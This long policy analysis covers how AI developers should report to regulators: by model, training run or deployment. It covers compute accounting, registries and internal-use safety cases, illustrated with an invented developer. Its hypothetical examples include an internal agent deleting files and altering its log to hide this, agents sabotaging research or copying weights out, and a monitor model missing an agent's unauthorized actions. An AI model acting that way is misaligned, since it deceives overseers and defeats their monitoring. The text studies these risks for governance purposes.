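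This flexibility has been expensive. When the SEC approved the plan in 2016, it expected the central database to cost roughly $37 million to $55 million a year to run. By the mid-2020s the yearly budget was close to $250 million, more than four times the top of that range. Much of the money goes to cloud computing, because the database has to store the records and link them every day. Brokers and exchanges also pay their own reporting costs. The 2016 forecast for the whole industry's costs was about $1.7 billion a year, most of it for brokers.

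There was also a dispute about who should pay. In 2023 the SEC approved a formula that divided the cost between exchanges and brokers, but a federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025. A regulator that requires a shared database needs to settle who will fund it and what it will contain.

The SEC has since narrowed what the database holds about people. In 2020 it allowed brokers to leave out social security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers. In February 2025 it also exempted them from sending the names, addresses and birth years of individual investors, partly because a single store of such data would attract thieves. The database keeps the customer code, so supervisors can still see that the same person placed two suspicious orders, which was the original purpose. To learn who that person is, they have to ask the broker, which takes longer.

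If an AI regulator required a similar record of every action by every agent, officials could choose the unit later, and Larkfield would not have to decide in advance whether to report by team or deployment. But a trade is already a standard event with a price, a quantity and a time, while an agent's action might be a single command or an hour of work. Somebody would still have to decide whether each action was unauthorized, and the record would reveal much of the company's research.

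### The cost of reporting to several authorities

Cost estimates for a single form don't include the combined cost of many forms. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which designs reporting templates for EU banks, studied this combined cost in 2021. EU lawmakers had asked it to find savings of at least 10%, and ideally 20%, for small and simple banks.

The EBA made 25 recommendations and estimated that they could cut those banks' reporting costs by 15% to 24%, or €188 million to €288 million. It recommended dropping some data for small banks, giving all banks more time to prepare for changes, and coordinating requests so that authorities did not collect the same data twice under different definitions. These forecasts are based partly on what banks told the EBA about their own costs, and banks have an interest in lighter reporting.

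Small banks were the focus because much of the work, such as reading the instructions and setting up the system, is the same whether a bank has 5,000 customers or 5 million. This fixed work matters less for the largest AI developers, but overlapping definitions affect them directly. If California counted a fine-tuned version as a new model and New York did not, Larkfield would need two inventories of the same systems.

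### What carries over to AI

The Legal Entity Identifier, the cheapest of these measures, addressed a problem much like the lack of links between an AI developer's reports. A common code for AI systems would solve only part of that problem, because a legal entity usually lasts for years, while a developer may change a model or its safeguards every few weeks. Regulators would need a rule for how much a system must change before it gets a new code.

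Form PF shows that a regulator can combine units to decide who must report, then separate them in the report. An AI rule could add up the training compute for a family of models to decide whether the developer is covered, then require an entry for each version. It would need a similar guard against double counting. If Larkfield distilled a small model from its agent version, for example, the rule would have to specify whether the agent version's training compute counted again toward the small model.

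Financial supervisors can also check a firm's report against another party's records, which AI regulators mostly cannot do. Both sides of a loan or trade usually keep a record, so if a hedge fund reports that it owes a bank $500 million, supervisors can look at the bank's figures. When Larkfield's internal agent deletes a file, Larkfield holds all the records, and in the earlier example the agent altered one of them. A cloud provider could confirm how much computing power Larkfield used, but not whether an agent had permission for what it did.

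Finance differs mainly in having money as a common measure. A supervisor can add the value of trades to get a desk's position, add desks to get a legal entity's, and add entities to get the group's, after removing what the entities owe each other. The totals must match the audited accounts, so an error at one level often shows up at another. The SEC and CFTC could also use assets to estimate how much coverage they would lose by raising the threshold for large hedge fund advisers.

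Even in finance, measures of risk can't always be added together. Suppose two desks each have a value at risk of $10 million. The combined figure is $20 million if their profits and losses always move together, about $14 million if those profits and losses are independent and normally distributed, and zero if the desks hold exactly opposite positions. But the supervisor can go back to the positions, which are in dollars, and recalculate the combined risk under a different assumption.

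AI regulators have no equivalent of the trading position. They can add up tasks, computing power, staff hours and spending, and check the totals against a developer's bills and accounts, but none of these totals measures danger. Larkfield's infrastructure team recorded 50 unauthorized actions in a quarter. The total would be the same whether all 50 were deletions of temporary files or one was an attempt to copy the model's weights to an outside server. A regulator could score each kind of action for severity, but there is no market price to check the scores against, and two reasonable officials could choose scores that ranked the same teams in opposite orders.

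Probabilities don't solve this either. Suppose each of Larkfield's three deployments has a 1% chance of causing serious harm in a year. If the causes are unrelated, the chance that at least one does is about 3%. The deployments share the same weights, though, and a hidden fault in those weights could affect all three. In the extreme case, where they only ever fail together, the chance is 1%, but all three would cause harm. A report with a separate risk figure for each deployment would look the same in both cases, so the regulator would also need to know which models and safeguards the deployments share.

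## Reporting by model or training run

Developers test individual models and budget for individual training runs, so a report organized by either unit can draw on records the company already has, with little need to reconstruct them. It is harder to decide when a changed model needs a new entry and how much compute to attribute to it.

### What the existing records contain

The test results in a system card, such as whether a model can break into a protected network, describe a particular set of weights, so a company total could not show them. If Larkfield's base model could not break into the network but its agent version could, the regulator would learn that the later training had probably added the ability. Larkfield would want to run these tests and write them up in a system card before release anyway.

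An entry about a training run contains less about behaviour, but it can arrive sooner. The developer knows roughly how much compute a run will use before it starts. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call training compute an imperfect proxy for capabilities, but favour it because providers can estimate it fairly easily. It combines the size of the model and the amount of training data in one number. For many language models, a common approximation is:

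*training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens*

Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, mostly its weights, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Larkfield's pretraining run of 8×10^25 FLOP would be consistent with training a model of 670 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens (both figures invented). Larkfield could also estimate the compute by multiplying the number of chips by their actual speed and the length of the run. If the two methods gave very different totals, the regulator could ask which input was wrong.

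Adding up compute by training run also counts each run only once, while adding up totals for models may count some runs more than once. Suppose Larkfield trained a second version of its base model, for writing code, with another 1×10^25 FLOP. The coding version's total would be 9×10^25 and the agent version's is 1.2×10^26, for a sum of 2.1×10^26. But Larkfield would have used only 1.3×10^26, because both totals include the same pretraining run. A regulator tracking how much training a company does should add up the runs, but to judge what one model might be able to do, it needs that model's total.

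### When a changed model becomes a new one

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model begins at the start of the large pretraining run and includes all later development by the same provider, before or after release. The Commission justifies this broad definition by noting that developers compress models, merge the weights of several and distil one into another, which makes it hard to say where one model ends. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, takes the definition to mean that the original provider's changes never create a new model.

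On this reading, Larkfield's base model and agent version count as one model in the EU. The reinforcement learning run added half as much compute as pretraining used and produced a version that can carry out long tasks, but Larkfield would only have to revise its documentation. As developers put more of their compute into post-training, one entry could cover larger and larger changes. The regulator would need to keep every dated version of the documentation to tell which weights an old test result applies to.

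The guidelines use a different test when another company modifies the model. That company becomes the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third as much compute as the original model's training. For Larkfield's base model, a third is about 2.7×10^25 FLOP. A customer that licensed the base and did the same 4×10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning would therefore need its own entry, although Larkfield did not. The Commission argues that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large change by someone else will affect the risk.

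It may be unclear who made the change. If a customer fine-tunes a model through Larkfield's online service, Larkfield may still hold the weights, and the guidelines suggest that control of the weights may be important. The customer may also not know how much compute Larkfield used for the base model. If it cannot estimate the figure, the threshold for modifying a systemic-risk model becomes a third of 10^25, or about 3.3×10^24 FLOP. That is an eighth of the threshold based on the model's actual compute, so Larkfield could impose duties on its customers by keeping its compute secret.

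Much smaller changes can matter too. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes institutions that quickly and materially changed the capabilities of open models with fairly small datasets and far less than a third of the original compute. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) describes a model that researchers fine-tuned on insecure computer code, after which it also began advising people who were unhappy with their spouses to hire a hitman. The one-third figure is only indicative, and the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. But a company that checked only its compute could miss such a change.

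California considered a fixed threshold in SB 1047, a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations would have created a separate covered model. That is 30% of the compute used to train a 10^26-operation model, close to the European share, but only 3% for a model trained with ten times as much compute. The European Commission prefers a relative threshold because training on a given amount of extra data takes more compute when the model is larger. A fixed threshold would therefore catch proportionally smaller changes as models grew. This might be an advantage, since small changes can matter, but it would also produce more entries.

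#### Substantial modification in California

SB 53 requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified version" of a model but does not define the term. As AGORA reproduces the law, each large developer's framework must describe how the developer decides what qualifies. Larkfield could choose a compute threshold, a rise in test scores or a list of changes that always count. Developers probably know best which changes matter, but two of them could make the same change and only one report it. Smaller frontier developers must publish transparency reports but not frameworks, so outsiders may not know how they decide.

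The law is more precise about compute. It counts later training toward a model's total, so Larkfield's agent version crossed 10^26 FLOP halfway through its reinforcement learning run.

SB 53 could apply to Larkfield before that point, because it also counts compute that a developer intends to use. The law covered Larkfield from the beginning of pretraining if it had planned both runs by then, but coverage began later if it decided on the second run later. An official could look for evidence of the plan in Larkfield's compute budget.

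#### Models that are "similarly safe or safer"

The EU Code of Practice lets developers do less for a model that closely resembles one they have already assessed. Signatories normally need independent outside evaluators, but, as the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains, they can claim an exemption by showing that the model is "similarly safe" to another that already complies with the Code. The comparison uses benchmark results and other characteristics, such as the models' architecture. Usually only a company that developed both models has this information. Developers also do not have to publish summaries for models that qualify as "similarly safe or safer", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

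This exemption avoids repeating expensive tests after a minor update. But if developers could compare each version with the one before, small changes could add up until the latest version was very different from the last one outsiders had tested. A regulator that adopts a similar exemption should require a comparison with the last fully tested model. It should also ask for tests of behaviour, because a model that had learned to recommend hitmen might still do as well as its predecessor on a mathematics benchmark.

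### Counting a model's compute

A developer close to a threshold has an incentive to leave compute out. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose seven principles to make this harder:

- Developers count all the money and compute that go into the technical work on a model, including abandoned attempts.
- They leave out the cost of producing open resources that others provide for free.
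- They can leave out work that only reduces risks to society.
- They use reasonable estimates where they cannot get exact figures.
- They submit an itemized report that an auditor can check.
- Regulators set separate thresholds for cost and compute, and crossing either one is enough.
- Regulators update the thresholds and counting rules regularly.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommended leaving out abandoned branches and repeated calculations. Casper and colleagues think this would let developers hide substantial parts of their work.

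The next table applies different counting rules to Larkfield's agent version, with two invented details added. Larkfield abandoned an earlier reinforcement learning attempt after 3×10^25 FLOP, and it claims that 2.5×10^25 FLOP of the successful run only taught the model to refuse dangerous requests.

| What counts | Total FLOP | Above 10^26? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each successful run separately | 8×10^25 and 4×10^25 | No |
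| Both successful runs | 1.2×10^26 | Yes |
| Both successful runs and the abandoned attempt | 1.5×10^26 | Yes |
| Both successful runs, without the claimed safety training | 9.5×10^25 | No |
| Reinforcement learning only, if Larkfield had released the base model openly | 4×10^25 | No |

The exemption for safety work is meant to keep a developer just below the threshold from skipping safety training to stay below it. But many kinds of training make a model both safer and more useful, so Casper and colleagues would require a rigorous justification that an auditor can check. Larkfield would have to show that 2.5×10^25 FLOP of its run did not improve the agent's abilities. That seems unlikely, since this is more than half of a run meant to teach the agent long tasks.

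The exemption for open resources creates a different loophole. Larkfield could publish its base model, download it again and count only the later training. Casper and colleagues suggest that developers should still count their own open releases from, for example, the six months before they begin developing the new model. Larkfield could avoid that rule by waiting seven months. Counting a developer's own models regardless of age would be simpler.

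Including the abandoned attempt makes work harder to hide, but it may exaggerate what the final model can do. If the attempt failed because of a hardware fault, it probably added nothing to the final model's capabilities and taught Larkfield very little. If the report lists the attempt separately, the regulator could count it when deciding whether a rule applies and ignore it when comparing models' capabilities.

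A cost threshold helps because developers can substitute money for compute. AI-generated text can be cheap but takes a lot of compute to produce. A developer could stay under a compute threshold by paying experts to write more of the text. That is expensive but takes almost no compute.

#### Distillation

A distilled "student" model learns from a larger "teacher" model. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for its DeepSeek-V3 model. Casper and colleagues point out that this figure excluded the cost of the more powerful, then unpublished teacher model, DeepSeek-R1. They would count the teacher, because the student could not have gained the same abilities so cheaply without it.

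Suppose Larkfield uses its agent version (the teacher) to train a small model (the student). Generating the teacher's outputs takes 1×10^24 FLOP, and training the student on them takes 5×10^24 (both figures are invented). The student's total is 6×10^24 FLOP without the teacher's own training and about 1.3×10^26 with it. Only the second total would make the student a frontier model in California. SB 53 does not mention distillation, and Larkfield could argue that the student had its own original training run, so the teacher's compute should not count. The EU guidelines might put both models in the same entry, even though they differ in size, weights and abilities.

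The total also depends on who owns the teacher. Under the principles, Larkfield would count all of its own teacher's training. A company that paid to use another developer's closed model would count the queries it bought, and one that used a free open model could leave out the teacher's training. Three students with similar abilities could therefore have very different totals. A student's entry should identify the teacher and list the teacher's compute on a separate line, so the regulator can see where the student's abilities came from without counting the teacher twice in the company's total.

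### Fable and Mythos: one entry or two?

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. It described both in one system card.

The EU guidelines would treat the two products as one model, since Anthropic developed both from the same pretraining run. Under SB 53, whether they need separate reports depends on whether changing the safeguards substantially modifies the model. Their weights are the same, which suggests one report, but the statute defines an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system", and someone could argue that a system includes its filters. A joint system card could probably satisfy the law either way, as long as it listed the intended uses and general restrictions of each product.

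Training compute and tests of the model without safeguards apply equally to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Two full entries would repeat this information, and anyone counting them would think Anthropic had trained two frontier models. But safeguards and incidents need to be reported separately for each product, or a reader might assume that the actions AISI recorded with Mythos 5's filters switched off could also occur in ordinary use of Fable 5.

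When two Anthropic products use the same weights, the best solution is one entry for those weights, with a separate part for each product's safeguards, users and incidents. If Anthropic later further trained one product's model, the two products would no longer share weights, and the changed model would need its own test results.

### Model registries and families

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers register their most advanced models in a single government database before public release. Each entry would include the model's size, compute, training data, general design, security and test results. The paper compares this to the US Food and Drug Administration's registers of drugs and medical devices, which help officials find the responsible company when something goes wrong. To limit the burden on developers, the registry would mainly collect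 information they already have and would not require them to pass any tests.

Hadfield, who co-wrote that proposal, argues that governments need to know which models exist and what developers know about them before they can write good rules. The disclosures would be confidential. Businesses that buy access to a model would have to check that the developer had registered it, much as employers check that a new worker has the right to work. Developers that did not register would risk losing customers, and the government could stop a dangerous model by suspending its registration.

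The unit of registration affects what a government can suspend. If Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shared one registration, suspending it would stop both, even if the problem lay in only one product's safeguards. If they had separate registrations, a government that found a fault in the shared weights would have to suspend both registrations and might overlook one. A single registration for the weights, with a separate number for each product, would let the government suspend one product or both.

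Registering every version separately could create a lot of work. McKernon and colleagues note that GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, began as a family of eight models and grew to at least 50. They propose letting developers group similar versions into a family and give full details only for the most capable. A new version would need a full entry if its size, compute or training data exceeded the family's previous maximum by 20%, or if it made a similar gain on a test of dangerous capabilities. Otherwise, the developer would report only the new version's name.

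Larkfield's agent version used 50% more compute than its base model, so it would need a full entry. Suppose Larkfield then trained it further in two steps of 2×10^25 FLOP each. The total would rise from 1.2×10^26 to 1.4×10^26 FLOP, an increase of 17%, and then to 1.6×10^26, an increase of 14%. Neither increase reaches 20%, but together they add 33%. The rule should therefore compare each version with the last one that had a full entry.

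The 20% test works badly for scores that have a maximum. A model that scored 90% on a hacking test could never improve by 20%, but a rise to 99% would mean it failed one task in a hundred instead of one in ten. McKernon and colleagues also suggest requiring a full entry when a model crosses a set score, such as 80%. That would catch the first model to reach 80%, but not the later rise to 99%. A second threshold, based on the share of tasks the model still fails, would help.

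Developers would have an incentive to put unrelated models in one family to save work. To discourage this, the proposal would apply the strictest requirement for any member to the whole family. If one version needed stronger security because it could help people make biological weapons, every version would need the same security. Models released more than two years after a family's first registration would go in a new family, because better training methods can make a model more capable without more compute or data. Two years is a long time in this industry, but developers would also have to confirm or update their entries twice a year.

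### Notice before training

An entry that arrives at release gives a regulator little time to prepare. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, argues for telling governments, and sometimes the public, about large training runs before they begin. A notice could include:

- the expected dates and compute;
- the training data;
- the model's expected capabilities and risks;
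- plans for monitoring the model during training;
- the location, owner and size of the computing cluster;
- security measures;
- who will test the model and how long they will have.

Government testers could then schedule staff for when training ends, and security agencies could help protect the run from theft or sabotage. Officials could also use the earlier notice to check whether the developer had kept its promises, for example if Larkfield said outside testers would have six weeks and then gave them six days.

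Belfield also points out that several of the figures should be consistent with each other. Suppose Larkfield planned to pretrain its base model on a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second and expected to use 40% of that capacity (both figures invented). At that rate, the declared amount of compute would take about 23 days. If Larkfield gave 90 days in its notice, the cluster could complete about 3.1×10^26 FLOP in that time, nearly four times the declared amount. There might be a good explanation, such as time set aside for repairs, but the regulator would know to ask for one.

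McKernon and colleagues considered registration before training but decided against it for now, because developers cannot give reliable test results that early and would have to register experimental models that they never release. Belfield answers the general worry about burden by arguing that companies already have the information, since a large run needs months of planning. This argument is more convincing for dates and compute than for capabilities, which the developer can only forecast before training. If developers filed a short notice before training and a full entry before release, regulators would get each piece of information when the developer has it.

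The European Commission already expects providers to estimate a model's total training compute before a large pretraining run. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, providers have two weeks from then to notify the Commission. If not, they should keep monitoring compute throughout the model's life. The notification gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains the method. In the invented Larkfield example, pretraining alone would have crossed the threshold, so the two-week period would have started before that run.

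Training dates and compute can reveal release plans and costs to competitors. Belfield therefore suggests weighing the commercial harm against the public benefit and sending the most sensitive details only to governments.

Belfield's earlier paper, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes how notice of large training runs could develop into a required risk assessment and eventually government approval for each run. Developers would then have a much stronger reason to split a run into smaller ones, so the approval threshold should apply to the model's cumulative training compute. The paper also assumes that progress will continue to depend on large increases in training compute. If developers found ways to make big improvements with small runs, governments would learn much less from notice of large ones.

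### Risks outside a single model's entry

Training compute and the number of parameters stay the same when a user lets a model work for longer. Suppose a model finds a way into a protected network in 5% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, 50 of them give a 92% chance of at least one success. A system card that reported only the 5% would be accurate but could badly mislead someone planning for an attacker with a large budget. Developers should therefore report how many attempts the model had and how much compute it used alongside their test results.

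A model's tools matter for the same reason. Casper and colleagues call GPT-4o a model, but ChatGPT running on GPT-4o an AI system. Samwald and colleagues apply the EU Code to models, but want developers' risk assessments to consider the software a model is likely to work with and the compute available when people use it. Developers who follow the Code also run lighter tests at chosen points in a model's life, and can tie these tests to a change in run-time compute or in what the model can access. Larkfield could therefore test its agent again before giving it control of a server, even though the weights had not changed.

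Risks that come from several models together are harder to include. Suppose Larkfield uses its small distilled model to check the agent's actions. In tests on other developers' agents, the small model catches 90 of every 100 unauthorized actions. It catches only 40 of every 100 when checking Larkfield's agent, perhaps because it learned from that agent and shares its mistakes about what is allowed (these figures are invented). Separate entries could describe both models accurately without revealing this problem. Larkfield would have to test the two models together and include the result in both entries.

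That solution does not work when the models belong to different developers. An attacker might use one developer's model to plan a break-in and another's to write the code. Each developer would see only its own model's part, which might look harmless, and neither could report the whole attack.

A report organized by training run can also miss a new model. Developers can merge the weights of two models with very little compute and no further training. The merged model might behave differently from both originals, but it would have no training run of its own, so the report would need to list it as a model.

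## Reporting by deployment

The same weights can be far more dangerous in one deployment than in another. Larkfield's public agent can reach only the files a user gives it, while the unfiltered internal copy can change the company's servers.

In the first quarter of the earlier example, Larkfield's internal agents took 59 unauthorized actions in a million tasks, or 5.9 per 100,000. Suppose the public agent attempts such actions at the same rate, does 20 million tasks in the quarter and has filters that stop 95% of the attempts (all figures are invented). It would make 1,180 attempts, and 59 would get through. A single entry for the model would show 118 unauthorized actions in 21 million tasks, or about 0.6 per 100,000. Separate entries for each deployment would show about 0.3 per 100,000 for the public agent and 5.9 for the internal agents. They could also record that each of the public agent's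 actions affected one user's files, while the internal agents' actions affected servers that several teams rely on.

Researchers disagree about how much an AI system's safety depends on the model itself. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor titled a post "AI safety is not a model property". *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply, accepts that some safety measures belong to the system or its deployment, but argues that others make sense at the level of the model. A reporting rule has to allow for both kinds of measure. Larkfield could make both deployments safer by retraining the agent, but a better public filter would not make the internal copy safer. Each entry should therefore name the weights and describe the setting.

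### What identifies one deployment

The table lists fields that would distinguish two of Larkfield's deployments. The details are invented.

| Field | Public agent | Internal agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deployment number | D-2 | D-3 |
| Model version | Agent 1.0 | Agent 1.0 |
| Tasks | Office work for customers | AI research and server maintenance |
| Safeguards | Refusal training; filters on requests and answers | Refusal training only |
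| Tools | Browser, file editor | Browser, code editor, command line |
| Permissions | The user's own files | Research code and shared servers |
| Users | 3 million customers | 400 staff |
| Human oversight | Users approve each purchase | Staff review a sample of changes |
| Monitoring | Automatic checks on every task | A log that the agents can also edit |
| In use since | 2 November 2026 | 4 January 2027 |

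The internal agents pose extra risk because they have weaker safeguards and wider permissions, and because an agent could delete a file and then alter the log.

Some of these fields are sensitive. Maheshwari and colleagues would ask developers roughly how many employees and contractors have each level of access, and how many can use versions with weaker safety filters. They would put the answers in a confidential annex for regulators, because a malicious employee could use them to find weak controls.

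A list of deployments leaves out models that nobody is using. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) points out that someone could steal a model's weights even after the developer has stopped running it. Maheshwari and colleagues cover part of this risk by asking who can access the weights of retired but highly capable models. A regulator could require a one-line entry for each such stored model, giving its location and the number of people with access.

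### Three questions about an internal system

Maheshwari and colleagues wrote their guide for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, and published it in April 2026. It offers one format for the internal-use reports that the California, New York and EU rules require from developers. The guide's definition of internal use includes unreleased models, as well as internal deployments of released models that have greater capabilities, wider access or weaker filters than the public version. Larkfield's internal copy would count even though the public can use the same weights.

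In each report the developer makes a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe. The safety case has to address both AI systems that do harm on their own initiative and employees who misuse, steal or tamper with a model. For each threat, the developer considers means, motive and opportunity. For example, an AI agent has the means to sabotage research if it is skilled enough to do so unnoticed, the motive if it is inclined to, and the opportunity if its permissions and the company's monitoring would let it.

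Evidence about an agent's means and motive comes largely from tests of the model, such as giving it an apparently unwatched chance to misbehave, while evidence about its opportunity depends on the deployment. The guide's questions cover what commands a model can run, how much of its code enters live systems without human review and whether it can increase its own access. If another AI system monitors the model, the developer should report what share of known bad actions the monitor catches and how often it raises a false alarm.

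The guide then uses three questions to decide when a report is due:

1. Does the system pose a higher risk than any system the developer has released?
2. Has anything invalidated the previous safety case?
3. Have three months passed since the last report?

A system is in scope under question 1 if it is more capable than the public systems, has fewer safeguards, or went through a new kind of training that makes misbehaviour harder to rule out. One new tool or an edited system prompt (the standing instructions given to a model) does not bring a system into scope by itself.

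Under question 2, a developer needs a new safety case if it does not have one yet, if the risk from means, motive or opportunity has risen, or if there has been a significant and unforeseen incident. The developer then has 14 days to submit a full update, or a shorter update if only part of the argument has failed. Otherwise, under question 3, the developer must submit a quarterly report, which can largely repeat the last one when little has changed.

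#### Larkfield's answers

Larkfield's internal copy is in scope because it lacks the public filters. When staff start using it on 4 January 2027, Larkfield has no safety case for it, so the first report is due by 18 January. If Larkfield concedes in that report that the agent has the skill to damage a server, but argues that any damage would quickly show up in the log, it is relying on the agent's lack of opportunity.

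On 1 March, Larkfield discovers that an agent has deleted files and altered the log. The argument in its safety case has failed, because the agent could edit the log that was supposed to expose it. The attempt to hide the deletion is also evidence about the agent's motive. Larkfield would have to submit a new safety case by 15 March, a day before California's deadline for the incident report. It might make the log read-only and test whether the agent could still get around that restriction. If nothing else happened, the next report would be due by 15 June.

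The outcome would be less clear if the agent had deleted the files but left the log alone. Larkfield could call that a minor fault and wait for the quarterly report. The developer answers all three questions itself, and a company under pressure will probably find fewer incidents "significant" than an outsider would.

Question 1 also leaves wider permissions off its list of conditions. If Larkfield added the public filters to its internal copy but let it keep its access to the servers, none of the three listed conditions would clearly apply, although the guide's definition of internal use mentions wider access and its general test is whether the risk is higher. A regulator that adopted the guide should add wider permissions to the list. Comparing the two risks is awkward in any case, since the main danger of a public agent may be misuse by strangers, while the internal agents could damage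 the company's own research. An older internal system might also fall out of scope because the developer had released something riskier, even though the internal system's access had not changed.

### What to disclose about internal use

Charnock and colleagues concentrate on what the report should contain. They propose four categories of disclosures, and only some of those disclosures would differ between deployments of the same weights.

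| Category | Examples of what a developer would disclose | Different for each deployment? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones; scores on tests of AI research skill; share of the company's internal computing that runs these models | Mostly no |
| Usage | Kinds of task; how long models work without human steering; share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews | Yes |
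| Safety mitigations | Monitoring and controls; attempts to defeat them; scores on tests for misalignment | Yes, except for some test scores |
| Governance | Forbidden uses; who has access; planned responses to worrying behaviour; how often the company reviews its rules | Partly, since many rules apply company-wide |

A developer that can't provide everything would start with four items: the behaviours it watches for and how it would respond, how its internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public models, the safeguards on internal models, and the share of changes to the training process that experts review. The last would probably be the hardest to report vaguely, because it is a number.

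The proposal asks about a developer's internal models as a group. Larkfield could truthfully report that its agents work unsteered for "minutes to days", and nobody outside Larkfield would know whether the agents running for days were the ones with access to the servers. Charnock and colleagues considered asking for the number of active internal deployments and how long each had been running, but gave this lower priority. It deserves higher priority for a regulator that wants to trace incidents to their source. Charnock and colleagues already expect developers to inventory their internal models when they set up the reports, so counting deployments should add fairly little work.

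They also compare putting the information in a section of a system card with putting it in a separate report on a regular schedule. A system card section is convenient, but the developer could limit it to the models that helped build the one it is releasing. Other internal uses, such as continuing research, might then go unreported. They prefer the separate report.

Charnock and colleagues go further than the IAPS guide on new uses. Suppose Larkfield starts using its agents to grade the safety tests of its next model. If its existing safety case already covers that level of risk, Larkfield could wait for the next quarterly report under the guide. Charnock and colleagues would still want Larkfield to report the new use, because grading safety tests is a privileged task that shapes how the company develops AI. They acknowledge that such changes may be frequent and that developers might rush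 the reports or fill them in badly.

### When small changes make a new deployment

A deployment can change every day without any further model training, as staff add tools, widen permissions or stop requiring approval for routine actions. Maheshwari and colleagues warn that changes that look insignificant individually can together make a system notably riskier than the one the developer assessed. Their quarterly report is a backstop for catching these cumulative changes.

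The danger often comes from combinations of tools. Suppose Larkfield lets its internal agents read stored passwords in April to repair servers, and lets them send email outside the company in May to contact suppliers. Each change could look like just one new tool, but together they would let an agent email the passwords to outsiders. Adding an eleventh tool to ten creates ten new pairs, which a developer will miss if it assesses only the new tool.

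Larkfield should therefore compare the current deployment with the last one it fully assessed, as a regulator might require for successive model versions. A rule could also name changes that always require a new assessment, however small they seem:

- access to the internet, or to systems outside the company;
- permission to change shared servers, monitoring records or model weights;
- removal of a safeguard or of a human approval step;
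- a new group of users.

Both of Larkfield's changes would appear on this list if the rule counted passwords as access to the systems they open. The list will go out of date, but developers can apply it more consistently than a general test of significance.

Giving every variation a full entry would be unworkable. Anthropic takes snapshots of a model at various points in training and also keeps a "helpful only" version without safeguards, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. If Larkfield ran three snapshots with two sets of safeguards and four sets of permissions, it could have 24 deployments, some lasting only a few days. Maheshwari and colleagues would let a developer that uses several similar models report on the riskiest and explain why the argument extends to the others. This saves a lot of work, but if an incident occurred in one of the other 23 deployments,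 there would be no entry to refer to. Giving each deployment a number and a single-line entry would fix that.

### Release dates, quarterly reports and first use

The simplest deadline for a report is the model's release, when developers already publish a system card. Greenblatt argues against this deadline in *Attaching requirements to model releases has serious downsides*, an August 2025 post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. Companies are usually in a rush to release a model and the process is already complicated, so staff will be under heavy pressure to finish anything that could delay it, even if the quality suffers. Tying reports to releases also uses safety researchers' time inefficiently.

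Greenblatt also thinks that most of the risk probably comes from internal use. A report at release comes after much of that use, could lead people to think that an unreleased model is harmless, and is awkward for models that a company never releases. He would prefer quarterly reports or, failing that, a deadline such as a month after release. The next quarterly report could include a model far more capable than the public ones if the company had used it internally for longer than a set period. He would let companies delay disclosure, perhaps by a few months, to avoid revealing a coming product.

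He admits that a scheduled report can also arrive after the risk has begun. A regulator that relies on one treats an earlier model's results as evidence about a later model. He argues that this is reasonable if progress is fairly slow and continuous, and if the company's safeguards could already handle the models it might train over the next several months, ideally six. If progress sped up greatly, companies could not keep their safeguards that far ahead and would have to report more often.

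METR wants developers to test for dangerous capabilities before internal use becomes widespread. It compares them to laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, which need strong security long before they have a product. By the time a model is tested for release, an employee may already have misused it, or an agent may already have sabotaged research. Greenblatt objects that requiring reports this early would make the rush worse, and that companies would resist disclosing unreleased models. The details would also get harder to specify as training and internal use became more complex.

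#### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview shows how much these deadlines can differ. Early signs in training suggested the model would be very capable. For the first time, Anthropic held a 24-hour review of a model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) before allowing widespread internal use. An early version went into internal use on 24 February 2026. Anthropic announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April, and offered it only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity.

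The table applies several deadlines to those dates, assuming that the 14 days in the IAPS guide start with internal use and that a quarterly report is due 30 days after the quarter ends, as in New York.

| Deadline | Report due | Days since internal use began |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before internal use | By 24 February | 0 |
| 14 days after internal use begins | 10 March | 14 |
| At the announcement | 7 April | 42 |
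| 30 days after the end of the quarter | 30 April | 65 |
| A month after the announcement | 7 May | 72 |

Here the quarterly report would have come more than three weeks after the system card. But Maheshwari and colleagues report that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its launch, long enough for a quarterly schedule to produce at least one report. When a model enters internal use halfway through a quarter, though, the quarter ends about 45 days later and the report comes 30 days after that. Greenblatt's case for quarterly reports is strongest for models that stay inside a company for a long time or never leave it, while the 14-day deadline works much better for a six-week gap.

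Mythos Preview is also a test case for his condition that progress should be continuous. Anthropic describes it as a larger jump in capabilities than most of its earlier releases. The most capable model in Anthropic's latest company-wide risk report was Claude Opus 4.6, so readers of that report would have relied on evidence about a considerably weaker system.

A report on Claude Mythos Preview before internal use would have been early but incomplete. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology (IST), notes that the most concerning behaviours emerged only in monitored internal use after the 24-hour review. Staff also used the model quite broadly, often with more access and less frequent human involvement than earlier models had, according to a system card passage quoted in the post *Claude Mythos Preview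 System Card*.

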